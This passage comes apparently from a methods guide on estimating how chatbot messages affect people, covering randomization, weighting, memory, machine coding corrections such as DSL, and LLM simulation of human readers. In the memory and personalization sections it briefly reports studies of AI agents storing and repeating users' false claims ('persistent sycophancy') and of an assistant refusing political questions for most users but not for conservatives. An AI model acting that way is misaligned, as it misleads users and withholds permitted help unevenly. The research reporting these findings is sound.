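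Researchers need to control how much a rewrite changes the length of a text. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), which used GPT-4 Turbo to change the politeness of prompts that people had sent to chatbots, strictly limited the difference in length and also adjusted for it. A limit stops the model from dropping whole paragraphs. But if researchers require exactly equal length, the model may pad the shorter version with new content, which is worse than a difference of a few words.

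Steered texts need these checks at every strength participants will see, because side effects can appear at one strength and not at another. In the leaf-blower example, someone who checked only the insults would have judged the reply at a strength of 0.2 almost identical to the unsteered one.

Finally, researchers need to read enough pairs to find uncommon errors. If they read 20 randomly chosen pairs and both texts in each pair make the same recommendation, they can be 95% confident only that the recommendation changes in fewer than about 14% of pairs. After 200 pairs without a change, that limit falls to about 1.5%.

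## When the user helps to write the text

Researchers can check a pair of rewritten answers before anyone reads them, but not a conversation, because the user writes half of it. If a saver asks about exit fees at turn two, the chatbot will probably mention them at turn three. A feature such as "mentions exit fees" therefore partly results from what the saver already had in mind.

Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a therapist and an internet troll who both get a rude chatbot in a randomized experiment. The therapist calms the chatbot down and has a fairly civil conversation, while the troll throws insults and the exchange gets much worse. A difference in outcomes between rude and civil transcripts would therefore partly reflect differences between the users.

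*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) shows directly that users' words change the assistant's next reply. The researchers rewrote single user messages in recorded conversations and kept the earlier conversation and the model the same. The rewrites changed what the assistant did next, and the pattern held for four models from three providers.

### A true effect with the wrong sign

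Suppose each factual claim the chatbot makes moves every saver 0.5 points towards its position. A conversation with no claims would move sceptical savers 3 points away and open-minded savers 6 points closer. Sceptics argue more, so the chatbot makes 10 claims in a conversation with a sceptic and 4 in a conversation with an open-minded saver.

| Savers | Change without claims | Claims | Change due to claims | Total change |
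|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | −3 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Open-minded | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The sceptics read six more claims and moved 6 points less, which suggests that each claim lowers belief change by 1 point:

(2 − 8) / (10 − 4) = −1

Analysing the two groups separately wouldn't help, because everyone within a group read the same number of claims.

Randomizing the prompt can help. Suppose a random half of each group gets a chatbot with instructions that add four claims to the conversation. The savers in that half move 2 points further than the others, and dividing 2 by 4 gives the correct effect of 0.5 points per claim. Fresh and Shin suggest using assignment as an instrument like this when researchers can influence a feature but can't set it.

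Like the information-density estimates in the *Science* study, the calculation assumes that the prompt affects beliefs only through the number of claims. Researchers also have to assume that the prompt doesn't increase the feature for some people and decrease it for others. A prompt that makes the chatbot rude could violate this assumption, because some users might argue back while others go quiet.

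### What researchers can randomize

Fresh and Shin distinguish several questions about a conversation, which need different experiments.

| Question | What to randomize | Is that enough? |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if we deploy one chatbot and not another? | The system or its instructions | Yes, if the system treats each user independently |
| Does the opening message matter? | The opening message | Yes, for the exact messages tested |
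| What if the chatbot had replied differently at this point? | The reply, given the conversation so far | Yes, at the points where researchers randomize |
| Does a ruder conversation change people more? | Nobody can assign a whole conversation | No, it takes further assumptions |

The political persuasion experiments described earlier mostly answer the question about deployment. Their results average over all the conversations a system has with different people.

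Where experiments are difficult, researchers can sometimes measure the persuader's habits in other conversations. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) studied how a text-based crisis line should allocate its counsellors based on their behaviour in past conversations. Habits a counsellor has already shown with other people can't be a reaction to the person now asking for help.

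### Randomizing each turn

To measure the effect of a single reply, researchers can randomize each reply separately. Before each one, a computer chooses at random whether to instruct the chatbot to hedge or to be confident, and the choice doesn't depend on what the saver has written so far. Savers who get a hedged reply at turn three then have, on average, the same history as savers who get a confident one. Each saver also contributes several randomized replies, so 500 savers with four turns each contribute 2,000.

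Two trials have randomized repeatedly in this way, but once per session or day instead of at each turn. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), psychotherapy students practised on a simulated client. After every session, the system gave them one of four kinds of review with equal probability, regardless of their history. Students decided when to practise, so the results give more weight to those who practised often. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), participants received a motivational message every day for 30 days from one of five systems, chosen at random each day. Some of the systems used past messages, so Monday's system could influence Tuesday's message.

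Researchers also have to decide when to measure the outcome. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* recorded people's beliefs after every message from GPT-5. About half of the participants barely changed their beliefs. The rest changed theirs substantially early on and then partly reverted, so a rating taken just after an early reply could overstate the change that remains at the end of the conversation. The two groups may not be distinct types of people, because the clustering method divides people into groups even if they vary smoothly.

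Turn-level randomization makes the groups of savers comparable, but a chatbot told to be confident may still drop the warning about exit fees. The same words can also mean different things at different points in a conversation. In Fresh and Shin's example, a chatbot's statement that it understands someone's concern may seem sincere after a respectful exchange and sarcastic after a dismissive one. If researchers randomize only after a saver objects, they learn only about replies to objections.

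### Replaying fixed messages

Another way to break the feedback is to hold one side of the conversation fixed. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded user messages to five models and replaced the models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". Average scores on tasks such as maths and coding rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller sample, scores rose by 0.069 when the word was used once and by 0.068 when it was repeated to match the original length, so shortening the conversation doesn't explain the improvement.

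They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it got the whole task at once. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the score. That share would probably be lower among ordinary conversations. For the tasks scored as right or wrong, the researchers had selected only failures, so a replacement could not lower the score.

The replayed messages stay the same even when they no longer make sense. If a chatbot writes "Acknowledged" where it originally compared two funds' fees, a real saver wouldn't then ask about the comparison. Li and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the recorded messages and exclude any effect of users adapting. The users were also simulated, and the outcome measured was the model's performance rather than anyone's beliefs.

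With real participants, researchers can show everyone the same chatbot replies in the same order. However, a saver who asks about exit fees and gets a prepared paragraph about tax may stop trusting the chatbot. Researchers can also let users choose from a short menu of messages, each with a prepared answer. Fresh and Shin note that limiting what people can write makes similar histories recur, which gives researchers more to compare, but the exchange becomes less like a conversation.

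### Weighting a two-turn conversation

If a conversation has already taken place, researchers can try to adjust for its history. Ordinary regression is poorly suited to this because a user's reply can be both a result of one message and a cause of the next. Marginal structural models, which epidemiologists use for treatments that vary over time, address this problem by weighting the observations.

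Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of 800 savers gets a confident or a hedged first answer. A confident first answer directly adds 1 point of belief change, but it also raises the share of savers who object from 25% to 50%. Objecting reduces belief change by 6 points. The chatbot then gives a confident second reply to 75% of the savers who don't object and 25% of those who do. A confident second reply adds 2 points for every saver who gets one.

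| First answer | Objects? | Second reply | Savers | Belief change | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | No | Confident | 150 | 10 | 1/0.75 | 200 |
| Confident | No | Hedged | 50 | 8 | 1/0.25 | 200 |
| Confident | Yes | Confident | 50 | 4 | 1/0.25 | 200 |
| Confident | Yes | Hedged | 150 | 2 | 1/0.75 | 200 |
| Hedged | No | Confident | 225 | 9 | 1/0.75 | 300 |
| Hedged | No | Hedged | 75 | 7 | 1/0.25 | 300 |
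| Hedged | Yes | Confident | 25 | 3 | 1/0.25 | 100 |
| Hedged | Yes | Hedged | 75 | 1 | 1/0.75 | 100 |

Without adjustment, a confident second reply appears to add 4.7 points, because the chatbot mostly gives it to savers who haven't objected. Adjusting for objections in a regression corrects this to 2 points, but it also makes the confident first answer wrongly appear to add 1 point. The regression compares savers who reacted in the same way, so it leaves out the effect of the extra objections that the confident first answer causes.

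Weighting avoids both errors. Each saver's weight is one divided by the probability of the second reply they got, given what came before. In the weighted data, savers who object are as likely to get a confident reply as savers who don't. The first answer needs no further weighting because a coin toss decided it. The weighted means for the four possible sequences fit this model exactly:

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = 5.5 − 0.5a₁ + 2a₂

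Here a₁ and a₂ are 1 for a confident message and 0 for a hedged one. With the second reply held fixed, a confident first answer lowers belief change by half a point. It raises belief change by 1 point directly but lowers it by 1.5 points through the extra objections.

The weights are correct only if the second reply is effectively random among conversations with the same history. Fresh and Shin doubt that an observed history captures everything about a person that influences both the next message and the outcome. This is probably less of a problem with a chatbot than with a human persuader. A chatbot that receives only text can't react to a saver's mood unless the mood shows in the text, and researchers can save everything the model receives. They could also have the model answer the same transcript 100 times to estimate how often it hedges.

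The harder problem is that almost every history is unique, so researchers have to summarize each one, for example by whether the saver objected. If the chatbot responded to how politely the saver objected, the weights will be wrong. Weights also multiply from turn to turn, so a saver who gets a reply with a probability of 0.25 at each of ten turns has a weight of more than a million.

### A framework for sequences

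Nakamura and Imai combine marginal structural models with GenAI-Powered Inference, using a language model's internal representations to summarize the history. They divide a text into segments, such as sentences, and code whether each segment has the feature.

To keep the weights manageable, they don't compare fixed sequences such as "always confident" and "never confident". They ask what would happen if the odds of the feature in a segment were δ times as high. If p is the usual probability of the feature given which earlier segments had it, the new probability is:

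q = δp / (δp + 1 − p)

For example, if 20% of sentences are confident, doubling the odds makes a third of them confident. If a feature never occurs after some pattern of earlier segments, it still never occurs under the new probabilities, so researchers don't have to guess its effect there.

The method's main assumptions are:

- People respond only to the text they read, and researchers assign whole texts at random.
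- The feature can change in one segment without changing anything else in that segment that affects readers, although it may change later segments.
- The model's internal representation of each segment fully determines its text.
- Whatever else the text contains, the chances of having and of lacking the feature can't fall too far below their usual levels for that point in the sequence.

In simulations with 2,000 to 5,000 readers and texts of five to ten segments, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. These simulations used artificial numbers in place of real sentences. Nakamura and Imai then applied the method to 2,085 responses from the Hong Kong experiment, using only the texts with two arguments. The argument about American commitments clearly shifted opinions when it came first but had much less effect when it came second.

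The researchers have not tried the framework on live dialogue. The Hong Kong texts were complete before anyone read them, and participants gave their opinion only at the end. In a conversation, the assumption that researchers assign whole texts at random fails because users write some of the text. An extension would have to assume that each reply is as good as randomly assigned, given the conversation so far, including the user's messages.

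### Finding the moment of persuasion

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, looked for the point in a conversation where persuasion happens. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input, to detect whether persuasion had succeeded. They trained it on conversations simulated by GPT-4o, about 100 for each outcome, then applied it after each turn of other conversations.

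In one test set of conversations, one person asked another to donate to charity. The probe was best at telling successful from unsuccessful attempts near the middle of the conversation, at turns 8, 10 and 12 of about 20. In conversations between AI agents, its accuracy peaked in the last one or two turns.

These peaks show where the outcome is easiest to predict from the text. In the charity conversations, people typically said in the middle whether they would donate, then moved on to practical details and goodbyes. Someone who had planned to donate all along would also say so at turn 8, and the probe would detect it even if no argument had influenced them. In one unsuccessful attempt, the probe's estimate of success rose near the end because the two people parted on friendly terms.

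The activations also came from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that took no part in the conversations. They can show what that model can detect in a transcript, but not how the persuader worked. The paper's correlations between personality and types of argument, such as the link between extroversion and emotional appeals, don't measure effects either. To measure an effect, researchers would have to change a message and see whether fewer people donate.

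### Personalization and memory

Two people who ask the same question may get different answers because the chatbot has information about them. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) randomized the user's political identity in 7,500 artificial conversations with six deployed systems. One system, Claude, refused to discuss politics with most users but engaged more often with conservatives. In real logs, comparing people who got an answer with people who got a refusal would therefore partly compare conservatives with everyone else.

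Personalization confounds estimates of a feature effect, so researchers estimating one need to know what information the chatbot had about each user. It does not confound estimates of a system effect, because it is part of the treatment.

Memory extends the problem to later conversations. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes "persistent sycophancy", in which an AI agent accepts a user's claim, saves it in a file and relies on it in a later conversation. A user who says in March that index funds are a scam could get advice in June that assumes this is true. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems and found more sycophancy than with ordinary chat history. *PersistBench* (2026) tests for the same failure on questions where the user's beliefs shouldn't affect the answer. These benchmarks measure model behaviour and not how memory affects people's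 decisions.

An experiment in which the chatbot starts with no memory of any participant avoids this confounding, but it measures the effect only on new users. To study established users, researchers could randomize whether the chatbot can read its notes about them. They also need to prevent the chatbot from applying what it learns from one participant to another. Fresh and Shin point out that otherwise the system would change during the experiment, and one person's outcome could depend on who came before.

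### Users who choose what to ask, and whom

People also choose which chatbot to use. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots, one using left-leaning sources and the other using right-leaning sources. In their first study, 412 Americans used both, in random order. Both chatbots changed people's trust in news headlines, even when the sources' political leaning didn't match the user's. They also changed trust when their answers were wrong or inconclusive.

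In the second study, participants chose a chatbot themselves, as people do outside experiments. He and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that Republicans on the social media site X tend to fact-check with the chatbot Grok rather than the more neutral Perplexity. If researchers had only data from people who chose for themselves, they could easily mistake differences between Republicans and other users for differences between the chatbots.

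Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether people seek AI advice on the decisions where it affects them most. Before each decision, participants said whether they preferred to use the chatbot for it or save the chat for a later one. For a random 1% of participants, one of these choices counted. The researchers assigned the chatbot at random among everyone else, so they could compare its effect on people who wanted it and people who didn't. They found no evidence that people wanted AI more where it pushed them further towards their first instinct. The chatbot pulled people who used AI at least weekly away from their first instinct more than it did others.

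Users' choices between models can also change the models. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) combines results from an experiment with training experiments and a simulation. In the first experiment, 1,884 Americans chose the same model again 71% of the time. In the simulation, feedback from politically different audiences makes initially identical models diverge. A later comparison of such models would measure differences that their users had helped to create.

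### What logs of real use can show

Most conversations with chatbots take place outside experiments, and their logs omit much of what users do afterward. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examines recorded conversations about shopping. If the user never returns to the subject, it counts their reaction as unobserved, because they may have bought the product, bought something else or lost interest. For the same reason, it doesn't estimate the effect on sales. It cites a July 2026 survey in which 57.5% of people who use AI at least occasionally said they had bought something because of a chatbot's recommendation. The same share said a chatbot had led them to decide against a purchase, so the survey doesn't show whether chatbots raise or lower sales overall.

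Even a full record of what people do after an AI answer can mislead researchers about the answer's effect. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics*, used data from people who had agreed to share their browsing, searches and AI use. These people searched Google more after an AI answer than at ordinary times. But someone planning a trip might open a few hotel pages, ask a chatbot about neighbourhoods and then run several searches, many of which they would have run anyway.

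To measure this, the researchers inserted fake events into the records, at moments when the same person had been browsing about as much but had not received an AI answer. The fake events couldn't have caused anything, so any rise in searches after them shows how much activity was already under way:

share reproduced = (P − Q) / (R − Q)

R is the number of searches after real answers, P the number after fake events, and Q the number at ordinary moments. For the 4.5% of AI answers that followed recent browsing, the fake events reproduced 76% of the apparent effect (95% interval 64% to 88%). Comparing the AI users with other people who had been similarly active over the past 30 days gave almost the same share, because a month of activity doesn't indicate much about what someone is doing right now.

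Comparing each answer with moments when the same person had been similarly active cut the estimated increase from 2.87 searches per hour to 0.79. The smaller figure is more believable, but it could still include the effect of plans that the logs don't record. In simulations where the true effect was zero, this kind of matching still produced a nonzero estimate when the timing of events depended strongly on details the matching left out. A realistic number of fake events was too small to reveal the error.

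## Language models as coders and as stand-ins for people

Language models can classify thousands of chatbot answers in less time than human readers, and simulate people's reactions to them for less money than recruiting participants. In machine coding, a model applies the codebook function, for example by labeling which pension answers are hedged, and real savers still provide the outcomes. In a simulation, the model also generates the savers' responses. The two methods need different checks because machine coding can put an answer in the wrong group, while a simulation can get people's reactions wrong.

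### How coding errors change an estimate

Suppose 1,000 savers read hedged answers and 1,000 read unhedged ones that are otherwise alike. In the first group 42% move their money, and in the second 50%, so the effect of hedging is −8 points. A model then codes the answers and gets a random 10% of each kind wrong. The answers it codes as hedged include 900 hedged ones and 100 unhedged ones, and the share of their readers who move is:

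0.9 × 42% + 0.1 × 50% = 42.8%

For the answers coded as unhedged, the share is 49.2%. The estimated effect shrinks to −6.4 points. In general, if errors are random:

estimated effect = true effect × (1 − a − b)

Here a is the share of answers coded as hedged that are actually unhedged, and b is the share of answers coded as unhedged that are actually hedged. The same error rate biases the estimate more when the feature is rare. If only 200 of the 2,000 answers are hedged, the model codes 180 of them correctly but also codes 180 unhedged answers as hedged. Half of the answers coded as hedged are then wrong, and the estimate shrinks to −3.9 points.

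Random coding errors shrink the estimated effect, but errors related to the outcome can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose now that hedging has no effect. A fifth of all answers, hedged or not, warn about exit fees, and the warning makes savers 10 percentage points less likely to move. If the model miscodes the warning ("fees may apply") as hedging, hedging will appear to make savers less likely to move.

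| Answers | Number | Readers who move | Model's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 1,000 | 50% | Hedged |
| Unhedged, with warning | 200 | 42% | Hedged |
| Unhedged, without warning | 800 | 52% | Unhedged |

Among readers of the answers coded as hedged, 584 of 1,200 move, or 48.7%. Comparing this with 52% gives an estimated effect of −3.3 points, although hedging has no effect. The model is 90% accurate in both examples, so researchers can't tell from its accuracy which problem they have. Recruiting more savers wouldn't remove either error.

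Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found errors of this kind in 35,618 LinkedIn job postings that a small language model had coded as remote or not. Remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than comparable jobs when the model's codes were used, and about 15% more after correction. The model seldom coded a job as remote by mistake, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid better than the ones it found. It tended to catch remote work mentioned at the top of a short posting and to overlook a single mention in a long one, and long postings were usually for better-paid jobs. About two thirds of the error in the estimated pay gap came from which jobs the model missed rather than how many.

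Researchers usually check a model's coding by reading a sample of the texts it labeled as having the feature. That check would have found almost no errors here, because the errors were in the texts the model labeled as lacking the feature. A model coding long chatbot answers could easily miss a single hedge in the same way.

### Correcting the codes with a human sample

Researchers can fix both problems by having experts code a random sample. In the exit-fee example, suppose experts code a random quarter of the 2,000 answers without knowing what the savers did. They would find about 50 answers wrongly coded as hedged, and about 21 of the savers who read those answers would have moved. Multiplying by four gives 200 answers and 84 movers. Shifting those answers and their readers to the other group leaves 500 movers among the 1,000 savers in each group, so the false effect disappears.

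The correction works because it uses the outcomes for the miscoded answers. Researchers who knew only the error rates might assume that the errors were random and divide −3.3 by (1 − a − b), which is 0.83 here. That would give −4.0, even further from the true effect of zero.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, turned this idea into a general method called design-based supervised learning (DSL). It replaces each text's code with:

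Z̃ᵢ = ĝᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ) × (Zᵢ − ĝᵢ)

Zᵢ is the expert's code, and ĝᵢ is a prediction of that code from the model's code and anything else known about the text. Rᵢ is 1 if an expert coded the text and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the probability of choosing the text for expert coding. Researchers compute ĝᵢ by cross-fitting.

The corrected codes look strange individually. If experts code 5% of the texts, a text with a prediction of 0.3 and an expert code of 0 gets 0.3 + 20 × (0 − 0.3) = −5.7. But Rᵢ/πᵢ is 1 on average, so the predictions cancel and the corrected codes have the same average as the expert codes would. A better model makes the result more precise, but the averages match however bad the model is, provided that researchers know the probability of choosing each text and that no text has a probability of zero.

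DSL was designed for studies in which the coded feature is the outcome, such as whether a new prompt makes a chatbot's answers more manipulative. Researchers then compare the average of Z̃ᵢ between prompts. When the coded feature is the cause, they can estimate the average outcome for texts with the feature as Σ YᵢZ̃ᵢ / Σ Z̃ᵢ. Replacing Z̃ᵢ with 1 − Z̃ᵢ gives the estimate for texts without it. The exit-fee calculation above is a special case. *LLMs for Social Science*, a set of lecture slides, also notes that DSL can handle coded features as predictors.

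Egami and colleagues ran a simulation in which codes that were 90% accurate gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tried DSL on 18 real datasets, including one where the task was to estimate the share of 500 texts that contained misinformation.

| Codes used | Typical error, in points | 95% intervals containing the true share |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 9.2 | 0.6% |
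| 100 expert codes only | 5.0 | 94.8% |
| Both, with DSL | 4.3 | 96.2% |

DSL was far better than the model alone but only slightly better than the expert codes alone. Its advantage over the expert codes depends on how closely the model agrees with the experts, and was close to zero on some of the other datasets.

The method also treats the expert codes as correct, although experts often disagree about whether a message is manipulative. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a correction for errors in the human labels. Ordinary coders label the random sample, an adjudicator rules on a random part of it, and the same kind of formula corrects first the coders' labels and then the model's. In tests on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the adjudicated labels. The adjudicator's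 ruling still defines what counts as manipulative.

As a rule of thumb, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts code 5% to 10% of the texts. For cases where expert codes are unavailable, *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) proposes a correction based on repeated measurements by the model. Repetition can reveal inconsistent errors, but it can't reveal an error the model makes every time, such as mistaking exit-fee warnings for hedging.

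### Choosing a different coder

Without human labels, a study's conclusion can depend on which model and prompt the researchers chose. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured this with 37 coding tasks from published social science. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with human labels and again with labels from each combination of model and prompt, and counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

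The best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about 50%. Drawing conclusions at random would have been wrong 62% of the time. The researchers also looked at what someone could achieve by choosing a model and prompt after seeing the results:

| What someone could produce | Share of hypotheses where at least one combination did |
|---|---|
| A significant difference where human labels showed none | 94.4% |
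| No significant difference where human labels showed one | 98.1% |
| A significant difference in the opposite direction | 68.3% |

The last figure counts every task in which at least one of the roughly 90 to 130 combinations reversed the result, so it doesn't mean that coding by a model usually reverses results. With GPT-4o, the average rate of reversals was about 4%. The table shows how much room a researcher has to cheat, or to keep adjusting the prompt until the results look sensible.

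The 31% may also overstate the risk today because the models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger models made fewer errors. The benchmark is also imperfect. It counted a difference that narrowly missed significance with human labels as no difference, and errors were most common near that threshold. But high accuracy did not reliably prevent errors. In one task, a labelling score of 0.96 out of 1 still came with wrong conclusions 16% of the time. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) likewise found that changing the model or prompt could change the size, sign and significance of estimates in finance and political economy.

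Baumann and colleagues found statistical corrections less useful than Egami and colleagues did. DSL and a similar method greatly reduced false positives, but they also missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than an uncorrected mix of human and model labels. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model led to the fewest wrong conclusions, about 20%. Both teams consider uncorrected labels unsafe, but they differ on whether a model adds much once researchers have a good human sample. The answer probably depends on the task. A team that can get 1,000 expert labels should compare the corrected estimate with the expert-only one before relying on the model.

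There are still good reasons to use machine coding. No team of fact-checkers would have extracted every claim in the *Science* study of political persuasion. If a critic names a new property that might explain a result, a model can code every text for it the same day. Machine coding also spares people from reading thousands of abusive or disturbing messages, although someone has to read the validation sample. And human coding is not always a high standard. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) had two people and GPT-5.1 sort 100 online posts by type of claim, and GPT-5.1 agreed with each person at least as well as the two people agreed with each other.

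If experts also code a random sample of the answers, machine coding can support a claim such as "the new version appeals to guilt in 8% of its answers, down from 12%". Without that sample, it is better suited to finding answers that people should read. Evaluators should fix the model and prompt in advance, report results under other reasonable choices, and hide the outcome from whoever does the coding. A model that reads a whole conversation, including the saver's final "OK, I'll move it", might code the chatbot as more confident because the saver agreed. Farahat found a hint of the same problem in a human reader, whose coding of remote jobs followed pay about three times as closely when the salary was visible.

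### Models as readers

If a model could react to persuasive texts as people do, evaluators could test thousands of texts overnight. Chen, Chen and Li tested whether models can do this, using 3,016 pairs of replies from the Reddit forum *ChangeMyView*. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's view and the other hadn't. They had eight models play the original poster and judge each reply separately.

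The models miscoded 41% to 46% of the replies, while random guessing would have miscoded about 50%. They scored between 0.08 and 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and GPT-5.5 did best. The models agreed with each other more than with people, so a vote among several models would probably leave many of the errors uncorrected.

The researchers then tested which features of the replies were associated with success. An odds ratio above 1 means that replies with more of a feature were more likely to succeed.

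| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to outside sources | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Content not in the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Assertive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

People and models differed most clearly on new content, which was associated with success among people and failure among models. The evidence of a difference on assertive words is weaker, because a significant estimate for people and a non-significant one for models don't prove that the two differ. Still, a researcher who tested confident wording only on simulated savers might conclude that it makes no difference.

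Replies that relied only on emotion succeeded with 41.67% of people and 24.34% of models. These figures are less precise than they look, because only about 1% of the replies, or roughly 60, relied on emotion alone. Replies that combined emotion with an appeal to credibility succeeded more often with models (49%) than with people (43%).

Nobody randomized these features, so the odds ratios don't measure the features' causal effects on people or models. This matters less for comparing people with models, since both judged the same replies. A bigger limitation is that the posters could have changed their minds without saying so, or only after further discussion, in which case some of the models' apparent errors would be correct judgments.

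The wording of the task also made a large difference. When the models predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers instead of playing the poster, all eight became harder to persuade. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from accepting about 80% of the replies to about 20%. An evaluator could therefore make the same text look very persuasive or barely persuasive by changing the model's role.

### Predicting effects and explaining them

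Simulations appear much more accurate when researchers compare average effects from whole experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reviews two large comparisons. Simulated and human effects had a correlation of roughly 0.5 across 156 experiments in psychology and management, and roughly 0.85 across 70 survey experiments. In the larger comparison, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But simulated effects tended to be too large, and simulations produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

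Even a high correlation doesn't guarantee that a simulation gets the effect of a feature right. Suppose researchers write answers about three pension subjects, each with and without a worked example, and measure how much each answer changes savers' ratings.

| Subject | Worked example? | People | Simulated savers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment risk | No | 2 | 3 |
| Investment risk | Yes | 3 | 2 |
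| Fees | No | 8 | 9 |
| Fees | Yes | 9 | 8 |
| Lost guarantees | No | 14 | 15 |
| Lost guarantees | Yes | 15 | 14 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.98, and both average 8.5 points. But worked examples add 1 point for people and subtract 1 point for simulated savers. The simulation predicts which subjects matter and gets the feature backwards. Its errors average zero, but they depend on the feature:

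bias = average error with the feature − average error without it = −1 − 1 = −2

A developer could use this simulation to choose which subject to write about, but relying on it to decide whether to include worked examples would lead to the wrong choice.

*A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (Hoang, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) also used *ChangeMyView* replies. Models that picked the more persuasive of two replies were right 57% to 65% of the time. Accuracy rose to between 73% and 83% when the same models rated properties such as how interesting or shareable each reply was, and a separate program learned from those ratings. The ratings are useful for finding persuasive messages, but this doesn't mean that making a message more shareable would change more minds. One of the ratings was how influential the reply seemed, which is close to asking the model to guess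 the outcome.

Simulation doesn't solve the problem of aliasing either, since simulated savers read the same texts as real ones.

### Adding real people to a simulation

Many researchers validate a simulation by showing that it matches people in one study, then use it without people in another. *This human study did not involve human subjects* calls this a heuristic approach and argues that it can't support firm conclusions, because nothing guarantees that the simulation's errors stay small or unrelated to the treatment in the new study. The match may also come from memorization if the model's training data included the original experiment. Of 53 validation studies in an earlier review, only one tested models on scenarios that couldn't have been in their training data.

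The alternative is to run a small human experiment alongside the simulation and use it to correct the result. One method, prediction-powered inference, applies the same logic as DSL. For the difference between two groups of readers, it can be written as:

corrected effect = human effect − λ × (simulated effect for the same people − simulated effect in the large sample)

Suppose that among 400 real savers, hedging lowers the share who move their money by 10 percentage points. When a model simulates those 400 savers, the drop is 5 points. Among 20,000 other simulated savers from the same population, it is 3 points, so the 400 were probably more responsive than average. With λ at 0.5, the corrected effect is −10 − 0.5 × (−5 + 3) = −9 points. Any bias in the simulation appears in both simulated effects and cancels on average, even if those effects have the wrong sign. Researchers choose λ to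 make the estimate as precise as possible, so λ is near zero when the simulation is useless.

The correction assumes that the real and simulated savers come from the same population and respond to the same kinds of texts, and that the model wasn't trained on the human responses. It also requires enough people to estimate the bias reliably.

The gain so far has been small, because simulated responses predict individual people poorly. In a study of moral dilemmas cited in the review, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was worth at most 1,275 extra human decisions. With a very large simulation, the effective number of participants is about n/(1 − ρ²), where n is the number of real people and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated responses within each group. A correlation of 0.35 increases the effective sample by about 14%, and doubling it would take a correlation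 of about 0.71. Better models could raise ρ, but people change their own answers from one week to the next, which limits how high ρ can go.

### Using simulations in a safety evaluation

Simulations let evaluators cheaply try hundreds of prompts, catch confusing questions or a broken chatbot before paying participants, and choose which texts to test on people. Choosing by statistical significance is risky, though. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate features really affect people, and simulations show significant effects for 81% of those and 83% of the rest. These are the highest rates in the review, though they may come from different models. The simulations would flag about 8 real features and 75 false ones, so a flagged feature would be no more likely to be real than one picked at random. Ranking features by the size of their simulated effects could work better, but evaluators would still need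 to confirm the results with people.

The ethical case for simulation is strongest for texts that could seriously hurt someone, such as messages encouraging self-harm, because no responsible researcher would randomly assign people to read them. For the same reason, nobody can collect the human responses needed to correct the simulation. Evidence from milder texts may not carry over. In the comparison of 156 experiments, the share of main effects that models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics.

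A strong simulated reaction to such a text can justify extra safeguards, because blocking a harmless message usually matters little. But a weak reaction is not good evidence that the text is safe, because models may respond less than people do to purely emotional appeals, as Chen and colleagues' small sample suggests. A simulation could then miss messages that work on a frightened or lonely person.
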